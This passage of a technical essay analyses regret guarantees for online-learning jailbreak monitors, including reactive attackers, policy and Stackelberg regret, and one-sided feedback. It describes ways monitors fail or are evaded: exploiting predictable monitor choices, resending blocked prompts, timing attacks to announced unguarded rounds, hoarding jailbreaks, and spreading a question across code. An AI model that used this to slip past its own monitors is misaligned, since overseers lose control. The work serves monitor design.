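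| Exchanges | Attacks | Standard bound | Small-loss bound, best sequence misses nothing | Small-loss bound, best sequence misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 8,900 | 158 | 188 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 30,000 | 181 | 326 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 101,000 | 204 | 782 |

At 100 million exchanges, the small-loss bound allows extra errors equal to 2% to 8% of the number of attacks, while the standard bound allows ten times as many errors as there are attacks. At one million exchanges, the small-loss bound still allows more than 100 extra errors, so a monitor that never flags anything still passes. Most of the 158 extra errors come from having to locate ten changes among a million rounds, and a perfect comparator doesn't reduce that part.

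Choosing the best η again requires knowing L* in advance. L* also includes false alarms. A sequence that wrongly flags 0.05% of traffic makes 500 false alarms per million exchanges. If each adds a loss of 0.001, together they add only 0.5 to L*, but if each adds 0.2, they add 100, as much as missing every attack.

Jun and colleagues proved a small-loss bound for every stretch of rounds. The bound is of order log(s) × √(L* log N) plus powers of log s, where s is the last round of the stretch and L* is the loss of the best single candidate within it. They give no constants, so an operator can't convert the bound into a number of misses.

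An operator can measure afterwards how pessimistic the standard analysis was. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives an exact formula for the regret of Hedge-like algorithms, in which each round contributes a term that depends on how the candidates actually differed. On 1,275 days of returns for 25 stocks in the S&P 500, these terms (before multiplying by the learning rate) added up to 0.32, compared with a worst case of about 159.

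### A stream of known attacks

The standard bound is much smaller relative to the number of attacks if every round is an attack. Suppose an operator has collected 10,000 labelled attacks and updates the weights only on those. The two contributions are now 33 and 79, which sum to 112. Multiplying by 5,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 750 additional misses, or 7.5% of the attacks, beyond those the best sequence misses.

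A candidate that flags everything would win this game, so the operator first has to set each candidate's threshold to keep its false-alarm rate acceptable. If each candidate wrongly flags at most 0.05% of harmless traffic, and the operator picks among them at random with weights that don't depend on the current exchange, the false-alarm rate is still at most 0.05% on average.

The result depends heavily on how many attacks there are and how often the best monitor changes:

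| Labelled attacks | Changes of best monitor | Extra misses allowed | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 122 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 748 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,077 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 211 | 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 57 | 57% |

The last row repeats the million-exchange example without the harmless exchanges. The guarantee is no longer vacuous, but a monitor can satisfy it while missing more than half the attacks.

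These figures assume the operator knew the number of changes in advance. If the operator tunes for ten changes and attackers force 100, the guarantee for 10,000 attacks rises from 2,077 extra misses to about 3,700. The figures are also averages over the algorithm's random choices, so an unlucky run can do worse, though the chance of more than about 120 further misses is below 5%.

The biggest assumption is that the attacks are labeled. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, then 100 million exchanges contain 10,000 attacks, and somebody has to find them, including those that every monitor missed. Red-teaming provides labels easily, but the guarantee then covers only the red-teamers' attacks.

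### How long does a stretch have to be?

Strongly adaptive bounds cover every stretch of rounds, but on a short stretch the bound exceeds the number of rounds and is vacuous. In the 2015 bound of Daniely and colleagues, weighing copies of the learning algorithm against one another adds 40 log(s + 1) × √τ to the regret on a stretch of τ rounds ending at round s. This term is less than τ only if τ exceeds (40 log(s + 1))².

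Daniely and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their count of active copies, ⌊log t⌋ + 1, is correct only in base 2. With that base, the shortest informative stretch at round one million is about 636,000 rounds. The proof also works with natural logarithms, which reduce the stretch to 305,000 rounds. Much of that length comes from generous rounding, and without it the same argument gives about 15,000 rounds.

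The corresponding term for CBCE, the coin-betting method, is 8√(τ(7 ln s + 5)), which is below τ once τ passes about 6,500. All these figures omit the regret of the restarted copies, so the true minimum length is somewhat greater in each case.

A stretch of 6,500 exchanges contains less than one attack on average. An operator needs the bound to be smaller than the number of attacks in the stretch, and neither method achieves this on any stretch of the million exchanges. On the stream of 10,000 labelled attacks, CBCE's term becomes informative at about 4,400 attacks. The 2015 bound is vacuous for every stretch of that stream unless we both use natural logarithms and remove the rounding.

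Fixed Share gives a much stronger guarantee if the operator can specify the length of the stretch in advance. When tuned to stretches of 1,000 attacks, again with 20 monitors, it guarantees at most 74 extra misses in any such stretch. This guarantee is probably more useful for an operator who reviews the monitor on a regular schedule.

The algorithms can work well even where their bounds are vacuous. Jun and colleagues ran a test with 1,000 experts and 900 rounds, in which the best expert changed every 300 rounds. The coin-betting formula gives a regret bound of about 1,000 for the last 300 rounds, more than three times the maximum possible regret. CBCE still caught up after each change, and did so faster than Fixed Share, even though Fixed Share had been given the true number of changes. This is evidence that the methods adapt, but Jun and colleagues built the stream to have clear changes.

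### What is there to gain by switching?

Even a tight guarantee against the best changing sequence is worth little if that sequence barely beats the best single monitor. Balsubramani measures this with a quantity called the tracking gain. For a limit of m switches it is

tracking gain = (loss of the best single expert − loss of the best sequence with at most m switches) / T.

Computing it requires only a table of every expert's loss in every round, so an operator could check past data before running any switching algorithm.

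Balsubramani compared four real streams with a constructed one that had eight experts and four segments of 500 rounds. In each constructed segment, the leader had an average loss of 0.15 and the other experts had between 0.45 and 0.75. The real streams were household electricity demand, regional electricity demand, the load on transformers, and a set of share prices, with eight standard forecasting rules as the experts. With three switches allowed, the tracking gain was 0.284 on the constructed stream and between 0.0005 and 0.0014 on the real ones. The same forecaster was best in all four quarters of each real stream. None of the algorithms tested, including Fixed Share, beat the best single forecaster on any real stream.

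None of this was jailbreak data, and electricity demand has no opponent who abandons a tactic once it stops working. Jailbreak traffic might look more like the constructed stream. Still, the comparison is a reason not to infer a benefit from experiments with planted changes, such as the test by Jun and colleagues.

Frequent changes of leader don't imply a large gain either. The leader over a recent window changed 432 times per thousand rounds on the share-price stream and 15 times on the regional-demand stream, yet the two streams had similar tracking gains. With no limit on switches, the gains on the real streams rose to between 0.09 and 0.23, but this took 5,000 to 27,000 switches. A regret bound that allows for that many switches would be very large.

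Switching between experts is guaranteed to help only if the tracking gain per round exceeds the regret bound per round. On the constructed stream, the best sequence of experts has a total loss 568 lower than that of the best single expert over 2,000 rounds. The Fixed Share bound is 176, so the algorithm is guaranteed a lower expected loss than the best single expert. At the gains on the real streams, the same formula would give that guarantee only after between 15 million and 130 million rounds.

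For a monitor that screens ordinary traffic, the comparison is worse. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, switching can prevent at most 0.0001 misses per exchange. The Fixed Share bound for a million exchanges is 0.0089 per exchange, which is 89 times as large.

### One severe miss

So far, every miss has counted as a loss of 1. If misses differ in severity, the operator has to either scale the losses so that the worst harm counts as 1 or cap them.

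Scaling losses by severity makes the bound very large when measured in ordinary harms. In the earlier illustration based on Anthropic's draft severity scale, a critical jailbreak counts as 1 and a low-severity one as 0.008. The guarantee for 10,000 attacks is still 748 units of loss, which allows 748 extra critical misses or 93,500 extra low-severity ones, more than nine times the number of attacks. A small-loss bound with a perfect comparator reduces the allowance to 112 critical misses, which no operator would accept for weapons of mass destruction.

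A ceiling on losses has the opposite problem, because the algorithm would treat a catastrophic miss like a moderately bad one. In one experiment, Jun and colleagues divided an unbounded loss by five and counted anything still above 1 as 1. That was reasonable there because losses rarely reached the ceiling, but for a monitor, the exchanges above the ceiling matter most.

The operator could run a separate game for critical attacks alone, but it would have very few rounds to learn from. With 20 critical attacks, 20 candidate monitors and one change in which monitor is best, the standard bound is about 10 extra misses, or half of the critical attacks.

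Averages hide severe misses even when the bound is tight. Suppose an algorithm matches its comparator except that it misses one critical attack each time the number of rounds doubles. After a million rounds it has missed about 20, so its regret per round is about 0.00002. Because that average keeps falling towards zero, the algorithm is technically "no-regret", even though it will keep missing critical attacks indefinitely.

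### Slow-growing regret with an unbounded worst moment

Control theory has a proof that regret and worst-case harm can come apart completely. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studies a system whose state x is a single number that a controller tries to keep near zero:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

Here u is the controller's action, and an adversary chooses the disturbance w, whose size is at most 1. The multiplier a is fixed but unknown, and lies between −Δ and Δ. Ho proves that 1 + Δ is the smallest bound on |x| that any controller can guarantee.

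Ho then constructs a controller that has low regret even though the largest value of |x| grows without limit. It follows the best controller's rule but adds a deliberate push at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last. If a mistake means that |x| exceeds a threshold slightly above 1, each push causes at most three mistakes, so regret against a controller that knows a grows only like log T.

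Conversely, the controller with the best possible worst case can have regret that grows in proportion to T. Suppose the cost of a round is |x|, and the adversary nudges the state to 1/(Δ + 1) and then stops. With a = 1, the state stays there, and it is so small that the controller learns nothing useful about a and never corrects the error. A controller that knew a would remove the error in one step, so with Δ = 9 the regret is 0.1 per round forever. Ho shows that both results hold when the cost is |x|.

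The first result applies to monitors if the loss counts every miss as 1 regardless of harm, just as Ho's first cost counts every excursion as one mistake regardless of size. Regret can then stay low while the harm from the worst miss has no limit. If the operator scales losses to the worst possible harm, no single loss can exceed 1, so the harm is no longer literally unbounded. Critical misses can still recur at a falling rate, which is a weaker but still serious problem.

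Ho's controller causes its own excursions by experimenting, and Fixed Share does something similar to a lesser degree. In the two-monitor example, Fixed Share kept half a percent of its weight on the wrong monitor, which would let through about one in 200 of the critical attacks that the other monitor would have caught.

The converse also has a counterpart in monitoring. An operator who fears a single catastrophic miss could block an exchange whenever any of the 20 candidates flags it. But if each candidate wrongly flags a different 0.05% of harmless traffic, the combination flags 1%, and the extra false alarms make its regret grow linearly with traffic. An operator who judged monitors by regret would reject it, even where it was the right choice. Unlike Ho's controller, which is proved optimal for the worst case, the combined monitor is safe only against attacks that at least one candidate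 detects.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, reach a related conclusion in a setting closer to AI monitoring. CENTRY is a theoretical design for a system that estimates the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and models, and restricts their use when an estimate exceeds its budget. Its restriction policy has regret of order √T under convexity assumptions. Banerjee and Raju use this to bound the average amount by which estimated risks exceed their budgets, but caution that the result does not guarantee safety at each step. They also say low regret does not imply that the restrictions reduce risk.

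CENTRY's stronger safety result needs a separate assumption about dangerous false negatives, cases where the true risk is over budget but the estimate is not. The regret theorem can't justify this assumption because its losses depend on the estimates. Monitors have the same weakness when their labels come from a stronger classifier. If the monitor and the classifier both miss an attack, the recorded loss is zero, and regret stays low however much harm the attack does. Limiting such harm requires a different kind of guarantee, such as one designed for irreversible errors.

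## Do the guarantees hold when attackers react to the monitor?

Most of the regret bounds still hold against reactive attackers but become much less useful, because regret evaluates each candidate monitor on attacks made in response to a different one. Policy regret and Stackelberg regret fix this by accounting for how attackers would have behaved if the candidate had been deployed. Algorithms can keep these two measures low only if attackers are limited in some way, and most of the limits theorists have studied probably don't apply to jailbreakers.

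### Why the bounds stay true

Hedge's bound holds however the losses are generated, so it still applies when attackers know the algorithm, its current weights and all its past decisions. But they must not know the random draw that decides which candidate the algorithm follows on the current exchange. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (2026) states this condition for algorithms that sample their predictions.

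The random draws also have to be made anew in every round. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves that, for an algorithm that adds new random noise to its calculation each round, low regret against oblivious adversaries carries over to adaptive ones with high probability. If each exchange counted as a round, an operator who drew one monitor each morning and kept it all day would lose this protection, because attackers could soon work out which monitor was running.

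Even with fresh draws, attackers can try again. In the earlier two-monitor example, Fixed Share kept about half a percent of its weight on the wrong monitor, so someone who keeps resending a blocked prompt would get it through after about 200 attempts on average, unless the operator bans them first. This adds only one miss in 200 rounds to the regret calculation, even though the attacker may need only one success.

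### What the comparator is scored on

The operator runs Hedge with η = 0.1 on the same two monitors, where A catches only tactic 1 and B catches only tactic 2. Every exchange is an attack. This time, the attackers work out which monitor has more weight and use the tactic it misses. Hedge then lowers that monitor's weight, the attackers switch tactics, and both weights stay close to one half.

Over 1,000 rounds, Hedge misses about 512 attacks. Each monitor would have missed 500 of those same 1,000 attacks, so the regret is about 12, below the bound of 19. But if the operator had run A alone, the attackers would have used tactic 2 every time, and A would have missed all 1,000. Hedge did far better than either monitor would have done alone, but regret doesn't measure this because it compares Hedge with each monitor only on the attacks Hedge faced.

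Regret can also make an algorithm look better than it is. As Arora and colleagues point out, an algorithm could find a choice that provokes attackers into using a method no candidate catches, and then keep making that choice. Every candidate would do equally badly from then on, so regret would stop growing.

Their example with Exp3 is closer to what real attackers might do. Exp3 is related to Hedge but needs only the loss of the candidate it followed. Suppose the attackers copy Exp3's calculations and set each candidate's loss equal to the algorithm's current probability of choosing it. The monitor most likely to be chosen is then always under the heaviest attack, and the probabilities even out. With 20 candidates, Exp3's loss settles at 1/20 per round, or about 50,000 over a million rounds. If the operator had used any one candidate throughout, the attackers' copy of Exp3 would have lowered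 that candidate's probability and the attackers would have shifted to the others, so its loss per round would have shrunk towards zero.

The problem also arises with measures other than regret. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) studies a seller who accepts or rejects requests, and compares the seller's revenue with the best possible in hindsight. When the requests depend on the seller's decisions, so does the hindsight optimum. For any fraction, however small, there is a two-period problem in which every policy earns less than that fraction of the optimum for the requests its decisions led to.

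### Policy regret

Let ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the loss in round t when the algorithm's choices so far were a₁ to aₜ. This notation lets the attackers' behaviour depend on the whole history. Ordinary regret against candidate i changes only the last choice and uses ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, i). Arora and colleagues replace the entire history:

Policy regret = E[ Σ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ] − minᵢ Σ ℓₜ(i, …, i),

where E is the average over the algorithm's random choices and both sums run from t = 1 to T. For oblivious attackers, policy regret and ordinary regret are the same. In the example above, Hedge's policy regret is about −488, which correctly shows that it beat both monitors.

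Their first theorem is a negative result. For any algorithm, there is an adaptive adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to T. The proof needs only an adversary who remembers the first move:

1. Pick a candidate y that the algorithm has some probability p of choosing in round 1.
2. In round 1, every candidate has a loss of 0.
3. If the algorithm's first choice was y, every candidate has a loss of 1 in every later round.
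4. If it was anything else, every candidate has a loss of 0 forever.

The algorithm's expected loss is about pT. Any fixed candidate other than y would have lost nothing, so policy regret is also about pT. Ordinary regret is zero, because all candidates have the same loss in each round. If an operator makes the first choice uniformly at random from 20 candidates, p is 1/20 and the policy regret over a million rounds is about 50,000. If the first choice is predictable, p is 1 and the policy regret is about a million.

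This adversary is contrived, but something similar could happen in practice. Suppose the operator's first monitor lets one jailbreak through, and attackers build on it to find a general method that defeats all 20 candidates. They publish the method, and after that the operator's choice of monitor makes no difference. If another candidate would have blocked the first jailbreak, and nobody would otherwise have found the method, the first choice caused all the later misses. No learning algorithm can prevent this, because the damage is done before it has learned anything.

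### Attackers with short memories

The second theorem of Arora and colleagues restores a guarantee for attackers with limited memory. An attacker is m-memory-bounded if the loss in each round depends only on the algorithm's current choice and its previous m choices. The operator slows down an ordinary low-regret algorithm by making it keep each choice for a batch of τ rounds and then update once on the batch's average loss.

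If τ is greater than m, the attackers' memory fills up with the current candidate after m rounds. For the rest of the batch they behave exactly as if that candidate had been in charge from the start, so its losses are the ones that policy regret needs. The first m rounds of each batch may be misleading, which costs at most m per batch. If the underlying algorithm's ordinary regret is at most R(J) over J rounds, its policy regret is at most

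τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term but increase the first, because the algorithm gets fewer updates.

Exp3 is a suitable algorithm to slow down, even for an operator who runs all the candidates on every exchange. Running them all shows how each would have judged the attacks that arrived, but the operator learns which attacks people would send against a candidate only while that candidate is in use.

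Exp3's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most √(7 J N ln N), which is about 20,500 for 20 candidates and a million rounds. With m = 100, the best batch length is 457 rounds. The first term is then about 438,000 and the second about 219,000, so the policy regret bound is 657,000 errors, if each error has a loss of 1.

| Attackers' memory (m) | Best batch length | Policy regret bound over a million rounds |
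|---|---|---|
| 0 | no batches needed | 20,500 |
| 1 | 21 | 141,000 |
| 10 | 98 | 305,000 |
| 100 | 457 | 657,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,121 | 1,417,000 (vacuous) |

The algorithm can run without a value for m, but this is little help in practice. The standard batch length that Arora and colleagues recommend is about 13 rounds here. Because that is less than 100, the theorem guarantees nothing until the run exceeds about 420 million rounds. An operator who knows m can lower the bound to about 558,000 by leaving the first m rounds of every batch out of the average.

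With batches, the regret bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T, and in 2012 it was an open question whether a better algorithm could avoid this. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) proves that none can, up to logarithmic factors, even if attackers remember only one round and the learner sees every candidate's loss on the input that arrived.

### Slow updates against fast ones

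Batching conflicts with adaptive regret. In the earlier example, Fixed Share moved most of its weight to the right monitor within 46 rounds of a change in tactics. An algorithm that holds each choice for 457 rounds can miss every attack until the batch ends, and then it has only one new average to learn from. Its guarantees can't cover stretches shorter than a batch, which strongly adaptive algorithms were designed to handle.

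Other methods may face the same conflict. Daniely and colleagues proved that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive if it sees only the loss of the candidate it picks, and an operator facing reactive attackers is in much the same position. A strongly adaptive guarantee for policy regret therefore seems impossible without further limits on attackers.

Arora and colleagues extend their theorem to comparators that switch at most s times. Each switch can spoil at most one batch, so the last term of the bound grows from τ to (s + 1)τ. The underlying algorithm must also have low shifting regret. For ten switches, a million rounds and m = 100, the bound is more than two million errors, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. Even if attackers remember only one round, the bound is about 540,000 errors.

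A memory of 100 exchanges is also shorter than it sounds. A busy service may handle that many in a second, while attackers remember what worked last week. If we count each day as a round and attackers remember seven days, then with 20 candidates the bound exceeds the number of rounds until the monitor has run for about 54 years.

### What counts as remembering?

An attacker who looks only at the recent past can still carry information forward for a long time. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an opponent who looks back only one round. The opponent reacts to the learner's first move in round 2, then repeats its own previous move from round 3 onwards. The learner's first move therefore determines all of the opponent's later moves, and regret grows by at least an eighth of the maximum loss per round. By Arora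 and colleagues' definition, this opponent has unlimited memory, because the losses in every later round depend on the learner's first move.

Jailbreakers who copy last month's prompts, which someone copied from the month before, behave similarly. The monitor's history can affect what they send even if none of them knows that history.

To rule this out, Liu and colleagues assume that memory decays, so that if two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action can differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. This assumption is especially strict in their theorem for an efficient algorithm that minimises a simplified form of their regret, which requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. With L set to zero, even two completely different histories can then change the probability of an action by a factor of at most 8/7. Attackers who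 used a tactic half the time when it worked would have to keep using it at least about 44% of the time after it had failed for months.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) recovers the √T rate by assuming that the attackers remember m episodes and that a small change in the learner's policy causes only a small change in their response. The learner builds statistical models of the environment and of how the attackers respond, then deploys the policy that looks best under the most favourable model that still fits the data. It keeps that policy for an epoch, which ends as soon as the data contradict the model. This is a better compromise than fixed batches because the learner is slow to change policy only while its predictions are holding up. An extension covers attackers whose memory fades geometrically.

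Part of this improvement comes from assuming that the attackers' rule for responding never changes. The learner can then study the rule and predict how attackers would respond to a policy it has not yet tried. This assumption seems a poor fit for attackers who keep inventing new kinds of jailbreak.

*Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) studies regret against the strongest comparator, which can choose any sequence of actions and receives the responses that sequence would have provoked. For some attackers, even with bounded memory, no learner can efficiently keep this regret low.

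### Stackelberg regret

A second line of research, strategic classification, started from spam filters, college admissions and loan applications, where people alter what they submit to get a favourable decision. The learner commits to a classifier, and each person then responds to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, defined Stackelberg regret for this setting and described it as a form of policy regret. Let rₜ(h) be what the person in round t submits when facing classifier h. If the learner uses hₜ in round t,

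Stackelberg regret = Σ loss of hₜ on rₜ(hₜ) − min over h of Σ loss of h on rₜ(h).

Ordinary regret, which this literature calls external regret, would score h on rₜ(hₜ), the submission written for the classifier that was actually running.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) shows that low regret of one kind can rule out low regret of the other. Its example has two spam filters, h and h′, and senders who can alter their messages slightly. The table gives each filter's average loss per message.

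| | Loss of h | Loss of h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Senders respond to h | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Senders respond to h′ | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Senders respond to the filter that is running, so only the losses of 0.20 and 0.25 can occur, and h is the better filter. But h′ has the lower loss in both rows, so it would look better in hindsight whichever filter the operator used.

Legitimate senders account for 0.75 of the 0.90. Three quarters of all messages are legitimate but written in a form that h would narrowly block. When h is running, the senders adjust these messages slightly and get them through. When h′ is running, they have no need to adjust them, and h would have blocked them all. Spammers also contribute, because another 15% of messages are spam that, unaltered, gets past h but not h′. When h′ is running, the spammers alter these messages and get them through.

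| Filter used for a million messages | Errors | External regret | Stackelberg regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 200,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| h′ | 250,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Any algorithm with low external regret has to use h′ almost all the time and so makes about 25% more errors than necessary. A strongly adaptive algorithm would only settle on h′ sooner. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, players who minimise external regret end up always defecting and earn 0.2 per round, while two players who copy each other's last move earn 0.6.

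The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are. In this example, most of the effect comes from harmless senders adapting, whereas in the model of Dong and colleagues only spammers alter their messages. Users of AI systems do reword harmless requests after a refusal, so the version in which harmless senders can adapt may still be relevant to monitoring.

### What low Stackelberg regret requires

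Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, Grinder, with a guarantee on Stackelberg regret. Messages are represented as points in a feature space, and the guarantee holds when each sender can move a message at most a distance δ from its original form. It also requires that senders consider only the current round and that the learner finds out afterwards whether each message was spam.

The distance limit δ lets Grinder work out the loss of some filters it did not use. The original message lies within δ of the one that arrived, so anything the sender could have written instead lies within 2δ of the one that arrived. If a filter gives the same verdict on that whole region, its loss is known, so only filters whose boundary passes through the region remain uncertain. Grinder uses this information to divide the space of filters into smaller and smaller pieces, and its regret bound is of order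 √T times logarithmic factors that depend on the smallest piece. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that this piece can become so small that the bound grows in proportion to T.

With a short list of classifiers, Exp3 needs no batches if people respond only to the classifier now running. Past choices then don't affect the current loss, so Exp3 can treat the loss after people respond as an ordinary loss. Its bound of 20,500 for 20 classifiers and a million rounds therefore applies to Stackelberg regret.

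Hutton and colleagues improve on this with an algorithm whose Stackelberg regret is of order √(T ln N), the same rate as Hedge. That is about 1,700 in this example, before constants. Their algorithm needs three things that would be awkward for a safety monitor:

- The operator must know which alterations are possible, in the form of a graph linking each submission to everything its sender could turn it into.
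- It must reveal the randomly chosen classifier before the person responds. If it keeps the draw secret, regret can grow in proportion to T.
- It must occasionally accept everything, because people who are sure to be accepted have no reason to disguise what they send. With 20 candidates this happens in about 1,700 of a million rounds.

Together, the last two would mean announcing when the monitor is off. Real attackers could wait for such a moment, but nobody in the model can, because who arrives is fixed before the draw.

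If one candidate makes no mistakes even after attackers respond to it, the problem is much easier. The operator can use each candidate until it errs and then discard it, which results in at most 19 errors with 20 candidates.

### Attackers who plan ahead

An attacker who expects to face the monitor again may give up an immediate gain to mislead it. For example, they could hold back their best jailbreak until the operator has settled on a weak monitor, or provoke false alarms to discredit a strong one.

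*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduces the attacker's incentive to mislead the learner by delaying the learner's response to what it observes. It assumes that the attacker values a gain k rounds in the future only γ^k as much as a gain now. If the learner waits D rounds before acting on any observation, the attacker can gain at most γ^D/(1 − γ) by misleading it. The attacker will therefore never give up more than this now, and an algorithm that tolerates small departures from the attacker's best response can learn from what it sees.

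Reducing that maximum sacrifice to 0.01 takes a delay of 917 rounds with γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 rounds with γ = 0.999. For strategic classification, the regret bound is of order (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4) × √d × T^(3/4), where d is the number of features. With a single feature, γ = 0.99 and a million rounds, the bound is already about 100,000 before constants and logarithms. As with batching, the remedy is for the monitor to react slowly.

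### Does it help to hide the monitor?

Operators usually keep the details of their monitors secret, so attackers rely on what worked before. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model this by having people respond to a weighted average of past classifiers, where each classifier's weight is multiplied by γ every round. They find that hiding the classifier rather than revealing it can multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or by the largest number of different originals that people could turn into the same submission.

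They explain that people keep responding to a classifier the learner has already replaced, so even a perfect classifier makes mistakes until people catch up. The remedy is again to update slowly. Their algorithm changes its classifier only after a fixed number of mistakes, which is 12 if γ = 0.9 and 111 if γ = 0.99.

This result is weak evidence against keeping a safety monitor secret. In the examples Shao and colleagues use to explain it, the extra mistakes are rejections of deserving applicants who were still trying to meet the old rule. For a monitor, these would be false alarms, but the main reason for secrecy is to prevent missed attacks. The analysis also assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that the learner makes no random choices.

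### Limits on what attackers can send

Another approach limits the attacks themselves. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025), the adversary chooses a probability distribution from a permitted set in each round, and the example is drawn at random from that distribution.

How precisely the adversary can aim matters when the operator tunes something continuous, such as a score threshold, instead of choosing from a list. An adversary with complete control can place every example in the range where the best threshold could still lie, forcing errors indefinitely even though the best threshold in hindsight makes none. Learning becomes possible if the adversary can't aim that precisely because every distribution it can choose puts little probability on any tiny interval.

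Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that, for any set of distributions, if linear classifiers can be learned against oblivious adversaries, they can also be learned against adaptive ones, although the rates may differ. The learner doesn't need to know the set in advance. The result would apply to the linear probes that Anthropic and Google use, and it suggests that an attacker's aim can matter more than whether the attacker reacts.

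However, their "adaptive regret" is ordinary regret on the examples that actually arrived, so the comparator is still evaluated on attacks made in response to a different classifier. Jailbreakers can also send exactly the prompt they choose. They have less direct control over the activations that a probe reads than over the text, which may make their attacks slightly less precise, but they can copy a successful prompt word for word.

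### Which limits fit jailbreakers?

Attackers share methods and keep archives, so a strict limit on their memory is implausible. The theorem makes a slightly weaker assumption, that after a monitor has run for m rounds, attackers behave as they would have if it had always been running. That could be roughly true if they would have found the same weaknesses anyway and methods developed against older monitors no longer work. It fails if an archived method defeats the new monitor and nobody would have discovered it under that monitor alone. Even where the assumption holds, m is the time a community of attackers takes to find and spread new methods. That could be weeks, which would make the bounds vacuous.

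*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) treats the delay before money launderers adapt as if it were a limit on their memory. A delay is more believable than a memory limit, but it doesn't imply one, because attackers who react slowly may still remember everything.

The assumption that attackers make only small alterations also fits real attacks badly. Some attackers got past Anthropic's earlier monitor by scattering a question across a computer program, which is not a small change to the text. The reply does have to contain something attackers can use, so a limit based on what it must convey would be more credible than one based on the prompt's wording. The operator would still have to express that limit as a distance or a graph before any of these algorithms could use it.

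Smooth responses are plausible when many users act independently, because a slightly stricter threshold would deter only some of them. They are less plausible when thousands of people copy a single published jailbreak that works.

Casual users may think only one round ahead, since they try a prompt, post it if it works and move on. But organised groups have good reason to save a method for when it is most valuable. An operator can't tell from its logs how many methods attackers are holding back, so it can't safely choose γ or the delay that depends on γ.

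## What happens when the monitor rarely learns whether it was right?

A monitor's operator learns whether an exchange was harmful in only a few cases, mostly ones the monitor flagged. Regret over a whole run can still be kept to about √T if the monitor sometimes flags exchanges it scores as harmless. But with such limited feedback, no algorithm can guarantee low regret on every short stretch. If the operator labels only a random 1% of traffic, the bounds for attackers who change tactics become vacuous in all the earlier examples of ordinary traffic.

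### What the operator sees

Reviewers can check each flag, though they sometimes misjudge it. They may learn of an attack the monitor missed weeks later, when someone publishes a jailbreak or investigates an incident, or never.

This biases the record in favour of monitors that flag little. In the earlier example with riddles, an operator who follows monitor A never records the riddles it misses, so A's record looks perfect and monitor B gets no credit for its ability to catch those riddles. In the extreme case, an algorithm that settles on a monitor that never flags anything will stay with it forever, because the algorithm can't get any evidence against that monitor.

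### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. In their full paper on it, published in 2000, David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long imagined a packing plant where workers can be sure an apple is good only by tasting it, which makes it unsellable. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives card fraud as a modern example, because a company must investigate a payment to learn at once whether it was fraudulent. For a monitor, tasting means flagging an exchange and having someone review it.

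Helmbold and colleagues found a way to convert an algorithm that needs every label into one that needs labels only for flagged exchanges:

1. Start with a deterministic algorithm that makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses when it sees every label.
2. Whenever it would pass an exchange, flag the exchange anyway with a small probability p.
3. Update the algorithm only when a review shows that it was wrong.

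Each of the M₋ misses now happens about 1/p times before a random flag exposes it, so the expected number of misses is at most M₋/p. The random flags add at most pT false alarms. Setting p = √(M₋/T) makes these two terms equal, and the expected number of errors is then at most M₊ + 2√(T M₋). *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) quotes this bound from the original work.

With M₊ = M₋ = 10 and a million exchanges, the algorithm flags about 0.3% of traffic at random. The bound is about 6,300 errors, about half of them misses, compared with 20 errors if the algorithm saw every label. If a false alarm adds a loss of only 0.001, the best balance is to flag 10% of exchanges at random. This reduces the bound on misses to about 100, but few operators would refuse a tenth of harmless requests to achieve that.

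A simple case shows why the number of errors grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T. Suppose exactly one of an unlimited number of prompt templates is an attack. With full labels, the monitor can identify it after one miss. With one-sided feedback, the monitor doesn't notice the miss, so attackers can send the template again. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, describe a rule for this case: pass each template until it has appeared √T times, then flag it once to check. Over a million rounds, this gives at most 1,000 misses, and at most 1,000 checks because each check requires 1,000 appearances. If instead exactly one template were harmless, the monitor could flag everything until it found that one, and would make only one error.

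### Which sets of monitors can an operator learn from?

Raman and colleagues studied how the difficulty of apple tasting depends on the set of classifiers. If no classifier in the set is perfect, the best achievable regret over T rounds is between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T). Here L is the set's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of errors an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when that learner sees every label and some classifier in the set is always right. For a set of 20 monitors, L is at most 4. With L = 4 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 700 and 22,000.

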